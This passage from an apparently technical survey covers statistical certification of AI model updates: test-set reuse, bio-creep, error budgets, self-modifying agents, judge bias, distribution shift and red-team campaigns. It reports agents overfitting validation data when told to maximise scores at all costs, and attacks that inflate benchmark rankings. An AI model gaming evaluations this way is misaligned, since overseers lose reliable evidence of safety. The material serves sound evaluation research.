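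That result is more reassuring for leaderboards than for certificates. A certificate compares one error rate with a fixed limit, so an inflation of two points can turn a fail into a pass. The experiment also relied on random search, which doesn't use earlier results, so it is closer to choosing the best of 30 versions once than to a long series of updates. Fregonara and colleagues note that methods that learn from earlier results could inflate scores more.

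Bertran and colleagues studied such a series using AI agents based on Claude Opus. The agents wrote training code, tested the resulting models and decided what to try next. In one condition, an agent learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far, which made a guarantee possible. The team allowed at most 50 tests and 7 improvements, which leaves about 14 million possible histories for the last improvement instead of 2⁴⁹. On five classification tasks, the guaranteed margins were between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and results on the reused and fresh data differed by at most 1.9 points. On all eight tasks, agents with this one-bit feedback did at least as well on fresh data as agents that saw exact scores.

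The agents overfitted heavily when the team gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In this setting, 38 of 102 checkpoints scored more than 10% better on the reused data than on fresh data.

Certificates for language models often cover several properties, and reporting each one separately gives developers more ways to overfit the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the test set size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of √k for k submissions. They also attacked four language model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question, then combining the rules that scored well. On the benchmark HELM Lite, the combined system ranked first on the reused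 questions but not on fresh ones in 0.8% of trials when the attacker saw only new record scores, and in 99.2% when the attacker saw the scores for each task. The paper does not determine how often this happens in ordinary development.

By the tree count, an issuer can keep the margin smaller by reporting less about each update. Suppose it tests ten updates on five properties, using the same 1,000 examples and β = 5%. If it reports a pass or fail for each property, every update has 32 possible results and the margin is 13.4 percentage points. If it reports only whether the update met all five limits, there are two possible results and the margin stays at 7.0 points.

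## Limiting total error over a long series of updates

The firm with the abusive-message classifier can stop reusing its test set and label 1,000 new messages for every weekly update. The developer can then study all earlier results in full, because they contain no information about the new messages. Each test again evaluates one fixed model on fresh data, with a failure probability of at most β. Over a long series of updates, error still builds up in two ways.

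False approvals accumulate over a series of updates. Suppose every weekly version has an error rate just over the 5% limit and a 5% chance of passing anyway. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% after ten weeks and 93% after a year. A false approval also affects later versions, because the developer builds the next version on the one that passed by mistake. Certifying a region of parameters avoids this accumulation, since a single certificate covers every later update inside the region.

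Error can also accumulate when every test is correct. Suppose a new version may replace the current one if its error rate is at most one percentage point higher. Ten such updates can raise the error rate from 3% to 13%, even though every approval followed the rule. Larger samples make it more certain that no single update added more than a point, but they don't limit the total.

### Bio-creep

There are good reasons to tolerate small losses. A faster or cheaper version may be no more accurate than the old one, and a rule requiring proof of improvement would block it. Similarly, drug trials often test whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. But if each new drug then becomes the standard of comparison for the next, treatment can get worse over a series of successful trials, a problem statisticians call bio-creep.

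*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies bio-creep in diagnostic software that a manufacturer can update without a new regulatory review each time. It measures sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update counts as acceptable if neither measure falls by more than five points and at least one rises.

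They compared several approval policies. "Fixed" keeps the initial model, and "Blind" approves everything. "Reset" tests each update against the last approved model, with a 5% failure probability per test, and "Baseline" tests it against the initial model. BAC (bad approval count) requires an update to be acceptable relative to every model approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window of 15 rounds to 0.2. BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) gives developers a larger allowance for later tests after each proven improvement.

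In one simulation, each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, and the two measures switched roles at each step. Each step was acceptable by itself, but two steps in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then got worse for ten rounds, better for the next ten, and so on. The table shows the final specificity and sensitivity, averaged over 50 runs.

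| Policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.7% / 78.8% | 69.7% / 69.7% |
| Reset | 71.9% / 71.5% | 80.1% / 80.1% |
| Baseline | 77.8% / 77.9% | 74.9% / 74.9% |
| BAC | 78.1% / 77.8% | 79.9% / 79.9% |
| BABR | 78.2% / 77.7% | 79.9% / 79.9% |

Under Reset, the software lost about seven points on each measure over 200 rounds, with about nine approved updates. Baseline prevented that decline. In the second simulation, however, once the software had improved well beyond the initial model, Baseline let later updates undo part of the improvement and ended about five points below Reset, BAC and BABR.

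BAC did well in both cases because it compares each update with all earlier approved models, including the best one. However, it can raise specificity more slowly than Reset. When every proposal was four points better on both measures, average specificity over 20 rounds was 75.3% under BAC and 77.0% under Reset, although both ended at about 80%.

BAC's limit applies only within its window. Each test uses part of the error allowance, which becomes available again once the test leaves the window. If the window covered the whole series, the allowance would never be restored, and the policy would eventually have almost none left for new tests, a problem known as alpha-death. Feng and colleagues conclude that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss in the software's average performance over time. To get both indefinite control and fast approval of good updates, they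 suggest that human experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### A budget for a series of any length

An issuer who wants one limit for the whole series can divide β into shares that shrink quickly. A common choice gives the k-th test a failure probability of

βₖ = β/(k(k + 1))

The proof that the total stays below β takes two steps. By the union bound, the chance of any false approval in the first K tests is at most the sum of their shares. And since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), nearly all the terms of that sum cancel:

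β × [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + … + (1/K − 1/(K + 1))] = β × (1 − 1/(K + 1)) < β

Each test's error probability must stay within its share of the allowed total, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Using fresh data for each test ensures this. The updates don't have to be independent, and their number doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

The table shows this for β = 5%, a 5% error limit and 1,000 fresh messages per test, using the exact binomial bound. The last column is for a classifier with a true error rate of 3%.

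| Test | Failure probability | Total so far | Errors allowed | Chance that the 3% classifier passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50% | 2.50% | 36 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% | 33 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.42% | 3.75% | 32 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 4.00% | 31 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 4.17% | 30 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% | 28 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% | 22 | 8% |

The same good classifier becomes less likely to pass with each test, so the firm should plan larger samples for later tests. Using 2,000 messages instead of 1,000 raises its chance of passing the tenth test from 40% to about 87%.

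If the firm knows that there will be exactly ten updates, it can give each one 0.5%, which is more than the shrinking budget gives from the third test on. Either way, it has to count failed tests as well as successful ones. It can save its budget by first screening updates informally on separate data and then formally testing only the promising ones.

Using fresh data for each test is expensive but makes a long series of updates feasible. Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of 6.2 percentage points for the tenth test, compared with 7.0 for ten updates on one reused set. For the hundredth test, the margin is 7.8 points instead of 19.0, but by then the firm has labelled 100,000 messages instead of 1,000.

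The budget limits false approvals, but whether it stops bio-creep depends on what each test has to establish. If every version must satisfy R(θ′) ≤ δ for the same δ, the risk can rise to δ but not past it. If every version must be strictly better than the one it replaces, then with probability at least 1 − β the series of approved versions never gets worse. If each version may be a point worse than its predecessor, the losses can add up even if every approval is correct.

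### A test that the issuer can inspect at any time

The binomial test requires a sample size fixed in advance, but the betting game described earlier for graded scores does not, so the issuer can check the result after every example.

To compare an update with the current model, the issuer runs both on the same examples and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining example, the update wins if it is right and loses if the current model is right. The issuer starts with a capital of 1 and bets a fraction λ of its current capital on the update each time. A win multiplies the capital by 1 + λ and a loss by 1 − λ. The update passes when the capital reaches 1/βₖ.

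If the update is no better than the current model, it wins at most half the time, so the game is fair or unfavourable. No stopping rule can then raise the average capital above 1. As in the earlier game, the probability of ever reaching 1/βₖ is therefore at most βₖ, however often the issuer checks the capital.

With λ = 0.5 and β = 5%, the first test requires a capital of 40, which an update reaches after ten straight wins, since 1.5¹⁰ is 57.7. The next four tests require 12, 14, 15 and 16 straight wins, and the tenth requires 19, so the number of wins grows slowly even though the shares shrink fast. Each loss halves the capital and takes nearly two further wins to make up.

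*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses this game with λ = 0.5 to decide whether a language model should keep changes to its own instructions. The parameters stay fixed, so these changes are not updates in the sense used here, but the statistics are the same. In one experiment, the models answered maths questions with some randomness, and no large improvement was available. A simple rule kept every change that scored higher on 40 reused questions. It accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and a separate audit classified 72% to 100% of them as no improvement. The weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. The betting test accepted fewer than one change per run.

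ZayxShawn applies the full 5% error limit to every test, so the guarantee covers each decision separately, not the whole run. With three runs per model, the published averages for the two smaller models correspond to one accepted change each, and both were false according to the audit. A 5% limit per test allows these two false approvals in nine runs. The proof also assumes fresh examples, but the experiments reused them.

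ZayxShawn defends the weaker guarantee by pointing out that a stricter method, which corrects for the whole stream of tests, sometimes missed the one real improvement. Which guarantee is better depends mainly on how easily the developer can undo a bad change. A few false approvals may do less harm than a missed improvement if monitoring would detect the damage within days, but limiting error over the whole series matters more if every later version inherits the damage.

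### Statistical Gödel Machines

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible for trained networks. In *SGM*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a statistical test and called the result a Statistical Gödel Machine. Their September 2026 revision uses the budget β/(k(k + 1)) with the betting test, though they write δ for β. An update must show strict improvement over the current model, which rules out bio-creep on the measured score as long as no test wrongly accepts an update.

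In one of the revision's experiments, a program estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals, and each update changes the number of intervals. An answer counts as correct if its error is within a set tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.001, the experiment compared a rule that accepted any change that looked better in a small screening sample with rules that also required a confirmation test on new tasks. The rule without confirmation accepted an update that was no improvement in 76.5% of the simulated series, while the rules with confirmation did so in none of 2,000. By the rule of three, that puts the true rate with confirmation below about 0.15%. Requiring confirmation took about 8.9 times as many evaluations.

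A rule that gave every confirmation test the full 5% also made no errors in this experiment. The result therefore supports confirmation on new data, but does not show that the shrinking budget helps.

A second simulation does show a difference. Each series had 40 rounds, with a mix of good, neutral and harmful proposals. The table gives averages over 2,000 series, for strong improvements that win 62.5% of comparisons and weak ones that win 55%.

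| Outcome | 5% for every test | Shrinking budget |
|---|---|---|
| Series with at least one false approval | 3.95% | 0.15% |
| Useful updates approved per series, strong improvements | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Useful updates approved per series, weak improvements | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Even without a shared budget, fewer than 5% of series had a false approval, partly because screening stopped many poor proposals before a formal test. Nearly all of those false approvals were of neutral updates, and only 0.05% of series accepted a harmful one. The shrinking budget reduced the risk further, but it lost three quarters of the useful updates when improvements were weak. Its 5% limit holds for any mixture of proposals, whereas the low error rate of the rule without a shared budget depends on the mixture in this simulation.

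Wu and colleagues also applied the method to an image classifier on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They set a limit of two tests in advance. The first update passed and replaced the current model, and the second did not pass.

Before each test, both models were frozen, and images were then drawn at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool. The test was an exact binomial test on the images where only one of the two models was right. If there were 100 such images, the updated model would need to be the right one on at least 61 to pass at the 2.5% level and at least 63 to pass at the 0.83% level. The new draws keep the test valid even though the pool is old, but the claim covers only the pool, not the population it came from.

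### Why late tests miss weak improvements

The revision calculates the test's power, meaning the chance that it approves a real improvement. The update in this calculation wins 55% of comparisons, and the test can use at most 512 comparisons. The last column gives the highest power any test could have with the same data and failure probability.

| Test | Power of the betting test | Best possible power |
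|---|---|---|
| Single test at 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st under the budget | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Part of the problem is the size of the bet. The team used λ = 0.2, so a win multiplies the capital by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. At 55% wins, the average change in the logarithm of the capital per comparison is

0.55 × ln 1.2 + 0.45 × ln 0.8 = −0.0001

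In a typical run the capital therefore doesn't grow, even though the update is better, and the test passes the update only after a lucky streak. A smaller bet works better when the improvement is weak. But spreading the capital over six bets from 1/64 to 1/2 reduced the power in the tenth test to 1.7%, because part of the capital was on bets of the wrong size.

No choice of bets can exceed the values in the last column, so later tests need more data. By a normal approximation, the best fixed-sample test needs about 620 comparisons for 80% power at a failure probability of 5%. For the same power, the tenth test in the series needs about 1,700 comparisons and the hundredth about 2,800. The requirement grows slowly, but an issuer who keeps the sample at 512 will reject almost every weak improvement after a few dozen tests.

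Wu and colleagues prove that in this setting, with a fixed cap of N fresh comparisons per test, the number of approvals is certain to be finite however long the series runs. The argument compares each real update with an imaginary one that wins each comparison with probability 1/2. Any sequence of N wins and losses is at most 2ᴺ times as likely under the real update as under the imaginary one. The real update's chance of passing is therefore at most 2ᴺ × βₖ, and the expected number of approvals over the whole series is at most 2ᴺ × β. An issuer who wants to keep improving indefinitely therefore has to change something, for example by letting the samples grow. The bound is too large to predict when progress would otherwise stop, since 2ᴺ has more than 150 digits for N = 512.

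### Results that the revision no longer counts as certified

The October 2025 version of *SGM* reported several certified improvements in trained networks. The revision keeps these experiments as historical or exploratory evidence because their reported bounds did not support the "accept" labels.

One case was an image classifier trained with a smaller batch size. Over 25 pairs of training runs, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by an average of 2.35 points, and the 2025 version listed a positive lower bound. The revision shows a lower bound of −79.66 points for the same data and withdraws the claim of certification. A bound that low is unsurprising with so few runs. Two accuracies can differ by up to 100 points in either direction, so the range is 200 points, and with 25 pairs and β = 10% even Hoeffding's margin is

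200 × √(ln 10/(2 × 25)) = 43 points

To certify a gain of 2.35 points this way, the team would have needed to know beforehand that no pair of runs could differ by more than about 5.5 points.

The gain is probably real, since the accuracies varied by less than a point between runs. The revision similarly notes, about another of its old results, that a negative lower bound doesn't show that an update failed to help. But there is no valid test, declared in advance, with records that show how it led to the decision. The revision also notes that the published bounds for LunarLander, a simulated landing task, stay below zero for every number of runs shown, although the 2025 version had listed an acceptance for that task too.

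A separate flaw in the betting rule printed in 2025 was that it carried the capital over from one update to the next instead of starting each test at 1. With β = 10%, an update passes when the capital reaches 10. If a good update raised the capital to 8 without passing, a useless one tested next could have up to an 80% chance of passing. In the revision's calculations, every test starts at 1.

### Successors for self-modifying agents

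The revision compares SGM with two 2026 systems for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. Both systems mainly change the harness, meaning the instructions, code and tools around a model whose parameters stay fixed.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; listed as *Safe Harness* in the revision) gives a rule that directly addresses losses on old tasks. The rule requires a minimum gain from tasks the agent used to fail and limits the average change on tasks it used to solve. Suppose the agent fails 20% of tasks, and its success rate on the other 80% may change by at most five points on average. The overall score can then lose at most 0.8 × 5 = 4 points on those tasks, so gains on the failed tasks must add more than 4 points to the overall score, plus a margin for sampling error.

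Each approval therefore comes with a guaranteed minimum gain. If the failure probabilities of all the tests add up to at most β, then with probability at least 1 − β the total improvement is at least the sum of these minimum gains. This is the reverse of bio-creep, in which the permitted losses add up.

The rule cannot approve any update once the agent fails very few tasks. If the agent fails only 3% of tasks, the permitted change on the other 97% could lower its score by 4.85 points, while fixing every failure would raise it by only 3, so the rule rejects even an update that does no damage. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that subtracts the losses measured for each update instead of the largest permitted loss. This second rule can approve further improvements, but it needs much more data as the remaining room for improvement shrinks. In the design they analyse, halving that room roughly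 quadruples both the number of tasks and the number of runs per task required.

They tested a related rule on the programming benchmark DS-1000, with 48 validation tasks for each group of proposals. Only 2 of 288 proposed changes passed. But when they retested the proposals on other tasks, 26% to 39% appeared to meet the targets, depending on how the agent had generated them. One rejected change had an estimated gain of 14.6 points from failed tasks, but its lower bound was 3.8, below the required 5. Further runs on a fixed set of tasks then supported a gain of at least 5.5 points, so the change was a real improvement that the original sample was too small to confirm.

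*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds directly on SGM. Each test uses part of a fixed error budget, and the system keeps the old harness if the evidence is insufficient. An agent's own changes can also alter the tasks and data it later encounters, a problem that fresh data does not remove. To account for this, the system subtracts a penalty from the measured gain, but the size of the penalty depends on a sensitivity that the issuer has to know. Sengupta leaves open whether the error limit still holds when the agent generates both the proposals and the data.

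The experiments don't settle this either. With its strongest base model, the system solved 34 of 52 software problems, compared with 29 for a control version, in a single run of each. But Sengupta left the SGM-based test out of these runs because it took too long, so the five additional solutions came from other parts of the system.

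## Errors that a larger sample does not remove

A margin allows for an unlucky draw of the sample, so it shrinks as N grows. It also depends on assumptions that N doesn't affect: the examples are independent, φ scores each of them correctly, and users will send inputs like the ones tested. If one of these is false, the formula still gives a limit that looks just as precise.

### Ten prompts from one template

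Suppose an issuer tests an updated chatbot on 4,000 harmful prompts and finds 120 harmful answers, or 3%. The exact binomial bound gives an upper limit of 3.5% at β = 5%. But the issuer made the prompts from 400 templates, ten from each, and a chatbot that gives a harmful answer to one prompt from a template will often do so for others from the same template.

The intra-class correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between templates. The average of m scores with variance σ² and correlation ρ has a variance of σ²/m multiplied by the design effect, a correction that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1965 work on survey sampling:

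design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 10 prompts per template and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between prompts from the same template, the design effect is 5.5, so the 4,000 prompts are worth about 4,000/5.5 ≈ 730 independent ones. The standard deviation of the measured error rate is √5.5 ≈ 2.3 times what the binomial formula gives, and a limit with a stated failure probability of 5% fails about 24% of the time. Writing more prompts from the same 400 templates hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 400/0.5 = 800 independent prompts.

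A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated workplaces, repeated trials of the same task had a correlation of 0.48. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that correcting for related questions made standard errors 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has the same maths questions in several languages, and three times as large on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage. When the standard error is three times as large, the questions give about as much precision as one-ninth as many independent questions.

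Datasets don't always label which prompts are related. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped prompts by similarity of meaning and found that standard methods can overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their corrected estimates are less suitable for a certificate. For one attack on the language model Mamba-2.8B, the standard interval for the success rate was 22% to 40%, and the corrected interval was 24% to 28%. When people grouped the prompts by hand, the same kind of statistical model gave an estimate of 20%, which is outside the corrected interval.

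The effective sample size is a heuristic too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the design effect corrects a variance, so the effective sample size can't be used as the number of trials in the exact binomial formula. If none of the 4,000 prompts fails, using a sample size of 730 gives a limit of 0.41%. The correct limit for ρ = 0.5 depends on how failures cluster within templates, and lies between 0.14% and 0.37%. With no failures, the issuer also can't estimate ρ from the data, because all the scores are the same. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from template to template, but it also assumes a particular form of variation.

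It is safer to count each template as one example, which makes N 400. The issuer can either average the ten scores for each template and apply a bound for graded scores, or pick one prompt per template at random before scoring, much as Lazem and Teahan kept one decision per patient. The table assumes an error rate of 3% and β = 5%.

| Calculation | Upper limit | Valid for any correlation within templates? |
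|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial, 4,000 prompts | 3.5% | No |
| Normal approximation, 730 prompts | 4.0% | No, needs the right ρ |
| Exact binomial, one prompt per template | 4.8% | Yes |
| Empirical Bernstein, 400 template averages | 6.9% | Yes |
| Hoeffding, 400 template averages | 9.1% | Yes |

The exact bound gives the best strict limit here, even though it uses only a tenth of the prompts. All three valid rows still require the templates to be independent draws from their population.

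The choice of unit can also change the claim. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 held-out prompts led to an answer worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt but counted prompts. The exact 95% interval for prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive answers, however, and nobody can work out the rate per answer from the published numbers.

### A judge that misses half the failures

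For open-ended answers, φ usually comes from another model: a trained cost model, or a language model that acts as a judge. Let s be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The flagged share p then tends towards

p = sR + f(1 − R)

and not towards the true harmful rate R. If the judge catches half of the harmful answers and raises no false alarms, a measured 2% means a true rate of 4%. With a million answers, the exact bound would give an upper limit of 2.02%, which is precise and wrong by a factor of two.

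False alarms raise p, so ignoring them only makes the issuer's test harder to pass, but missed failures can make a certificate false. In some of the simulations and comparisons in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the judge's bias was so large that uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value.

HC-RLHF's guarantee is limited to the average score from the cost model that Chittepu and colleagues trained. It does not cover how often people would call the answers harmful. The language model has also been trained to get low scores from the same cost model, which may favour harmful answers that the cost model misses.

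A guardrail certificate can partly address this problem because it bounds the judge's own error. If the judge is wrong on at most a share e of answers, then R is at most p + e. But the lowest bound that Lamb and colleagues obtained for e was 16.9%, so a measured p of 2% guarantees only that R is at most 18.9%. The certificate also covers only one fixed chatbot, so it no longer holds after the chatbot is updated.

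The effect of the judge may be largest for fine-tuned models, which are the ones that matter here. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that the rankings of fine-tuned models were substantially unstable when the evaluation setup changed, while the safest and least safe models kept their ranks.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

Solving the equation for R gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

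R = (p − f)/(s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language models and estimates s and f from a small sample that people have also labelled. In the paper's simulations with 200 human labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did.

For a certificate, the issuer has to add a margin for the errors in s and f as well as in p. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this by lowering the flagged rate at which a model passes. With n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless answers in the human-labelled sample, the model passes if

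p̂ < q − z √(q(1 − q)/N + δ²ŝ(1 − ŝ)/n₁ + (1 − δ)²f̂(1 − f̂)/n₀)

where q = f̂ + (ŝ − f̂)δ is the flagged rate to expect from a model exactly at the threshold, and z is 1.645 for β = 5%. Only the first term under the root shrinks as the judge scores more answers. The other two depend on the number of human labels.

Suppose the judge flags 200 of 10,000 answers. People label 2,500 answers and find that 100 are harmful. The judge flagged 50 of those 100 and none of the harmless ones. For δ = 5%, q is 2.5% and the formula requires a flagged rate below 2.02%, so the model narrowly passes with 2.00%. The abstract claims error control for finite samples, but the theorem adds terms of order 1/√n₁ to β, where n₁ is the number of harmful examples. With 100 harmful examples, 1/√n₁ is 0.1, which is twice β, and the theorem doesn't give the constant that multiplies it. The paper warns that the normal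 approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggests exact binomial bounds.

The issuer can instead use exact bounds to get a strict upper limit for R in two ways, each splitting β equally between two estimates. The first is to divide an upper limit for p by a lower limit for s, which works because p is at least sR. The second is to add an upper limit for p to an upper limit for the share of all answers that are harmful but not flagged. This is a cautious version of prediction-powered inference, which adds the judge's average on the large sample to the average difference between human and judge on the small one.

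| Method | Upper limit on the harmful rate |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 2.2% |
| Human labels alone | 4.7% |
| Flagged rate plus missed rate | 4.9% |
| Flagged rate divided by share caught | 5.8% |

The 10,000 judged answers add nothing in this case, because the judge is so inaccurate that the 2,500 human labels do better alone. By a condition from Feng, Shen and colleagues, if the true rate is 2%, the threshold is 5% and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers, the judge helps only if it flags fewer than about 0.5% of harmless ones. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

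The human-labelled answers should come from the updated model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured s − f, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using the same correction for two models can make the worse one appear better. If a judge caught 90% of an old chatbot's harmful answers but catches only half of the new one's, the old correction turns a flagged rate of 2% into an estimate of 2.2%, when the true rate is 4%.

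Labelling a random sample is expensive when harm is rare, so an issuer may prefer a sample with extra harmful answers. Lee and colleagues show that the division formula still works with such a sample if s and f stay the same, but that prediction-powered inference becomes biased.

Human annotators also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that an ordinary calibration measures how well the judge agrees with the annotator, not with the truth. Known human error rates can be corrected for if, for each kind of answer, the annotators' errors are independent of the judge's. That independence is doubtful for subtle harm. If the annotators and the judge miss the same answers, they will agree closely even though both are wrong.

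### When users send different inputs

Let P be the distribution that the issuer sampled and Q the distribution of inputs after release. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of examples. If φ lies between 0 and 1, the risk under Q can exceed the risk under P by at most this distance. For a list of possible examples z, the difference is

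R_Q − R_P = Σ φ(z) × (Q(z) − P(z))

Only examples that are more common under Q than under P can make the sum larger. Call the set of these examples A. Since φ is at most 1, the sum is at most

Σ (over z in A) (Q(z) − P(z)) = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

For continuous distributions, integrals replace the sums. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives the general version.

Suppose a certificate limits the harmful rate to 3%, and then new users arrive whose prompts make up 5% of the traffic. The distance between the old and new traffic is at most 5%, so the limit rises to 8%. Because the old prompts now make up only 95% of the traffic, the exact worst case is 0.95 × 3% + 5% = 7.85%, which occurs if the chatbot fails on every new prompt. If it fails on 40% of them, the rate is at most 4.85%. To allow for a shift, an issuer can subtract both the distance and the margin from the threshold. If δ = 5%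 and the traffic could shift by 5%, subtracting the distance alone leaves zero, so no sample is large enough.

The total variation distance between the test distribution and the distribution in use is hard to estimate. Two samples of long prompts may have no text in common even when both come from the same distribution, so comparing frequencies would suggest a distance of 1. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. By a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, but these similarities can't be converted into a total variation distance. Without some assumption linking the two distributions, a perfect test result places no limit on the risk after release, because all the failures could come from kinds of prompts that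 are rare in the test and common in use.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives another bound from how far inputs move and how much the model's output changes in response. This bound can be much tighter when many inputs change slightly, a case where the total variation distance may be close to 1. It requires a known limit on how far inputs move and assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same.

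*Available Guardrails* (2026) used CLINC, a dataset of user requests, to study a system that answers only when it is confident enough. Requests outside the system's scope made up 6% of the certification data. When their share rose to 30%, the accuracy of the system's answers fell to 75%. Reweighting the old examples to match the new mix restored accuracy to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting can't help if the requests look the same and only the correct responses have changed. When 5% of the correct responses had changed, recalibrating with fresh labels restored most of the accuracy, but the system answered about half as many requests. When 10% had changed, the recalibrated system answered none.

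### Monitoring after release

An issuer can't foresee every shift, but it can keep scoring live examples. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that computes an upper limit for the risk on the original data and, after each new example, a lower limit for the average risk since release. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one. The lower limits are anytime-valid, so constant checking doesn't add false alarms. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) also monitors risk, using the betting game with bets that the risk is above the limit.

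These methods make no assumption about the kind of shift, but the basic version needs a correct label for every example it uses. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses prediction-powered inference, which can reduce the number of labels needed.

A monitor's error guarantee covers false alarms, not missed ones, so the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence than a certificate. In *Available Guardrails*, a monitor that checked 2,000 examples had only an 11.3% chance of detecting that 2.5% of correct responses had changed. An average since release also reacts slowly, so many users may receive bad answers before an alarm sounds. If a chatbot has a risk of 3% for 10,000 examples and 8% from then on, the average passes 5% only after another 6,667 examples, and the lower limit passes it later still.

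### Approving updates while the data change

Retraining is a natural response to a shift, but the approval tests that prevent bio-creep control their errors only if the data distribution stays the same. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, a follow-up to the study of bio-creep, instead assumes that no candidate model's risk rises by more than V from one period to the next. This assumption is weaker than a limit on the total variation distance, because it allows changes that don't affect the models' errors.

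The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving everything to declining to make predictions. In each period it gives more weight to strategies that have done well on new labelled data. Declining incurs a fixed loss c, for example the cost of asking a doctor instead. Feng proves an upper bound on the expected average risk over all periods, and the designer can choose the settings so that this bound is at most c plus a tolerance.

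In simulations with 50 periods and 75 labelled examples in each, repeated t-tests worked well on stable data but badly when the distribution shifted after every approval. A fixed strategy designed for hostile shifts worked well under those shifts but badly on stable data. The new method, with 12 strategies, matched or beat the best of the four fixed strategies in every setting. On ten years of intensive care records, the first model's average loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 when nobody updated it, while the new method kept the average at about 0.08. Approving every update blindly did slightly better, at 0.075, because the data changed slowly and all the updates came from sensible retraining.

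The guarantee requires a value for V, fresh and correct labels in every period, and a safe way to decline. It limits only the average risk over time, so the risk can be far above the limit in some periods. In the simulations, the tolerance was 60% of c, and V was as large as the first model's risk.

### Someone searching for failures

A certificate for ordinary traffic limits how often a random prompt leads to harm, but someone who wants a harmful answer chooses prompts deliberately. If 0.1% of prompts make a chatbot fail, 1,000 random attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and a skilled attacker also learns from each refusal. Once a prompt works reliably, others can copy it and succeed nearly every time. Yet if that prompt makes up one in a billion of the certified distribution, it adds almost nothing to the population risk, however harmful the answer.

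The shift bound gives no useful guarantee against an attacker. An attacker's inputs concentrate on the failures, so their total variation distance from ordinary traffic is close to 1 and the bound allows a risk of nearly 100%. Chittepu and colleagues list users rephrasing requests to evade detection among the changes that could weaken their guarantee. Adding known attacks to the certification sample extends the guarantee to that mixture of attacks, but not to new kinds invented after release.

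To certify resistance to an attacker, the issuer has to treat each whole attack campaign as one trial. A campaign might be an expert spending up to a day trying to obtain a forbidden answer. Let φ be 1 if the campaign succeeds. Kaur stresses that a hundred prompts, each written in response to the last result, are one trial. Independent trials must each start fresh, with a different operator or random seed, and share no information. If 20 such campaigns all fail, the exact upper bound on the success rate is 13.9% for attackers drawn from the same population with the same time and tools.

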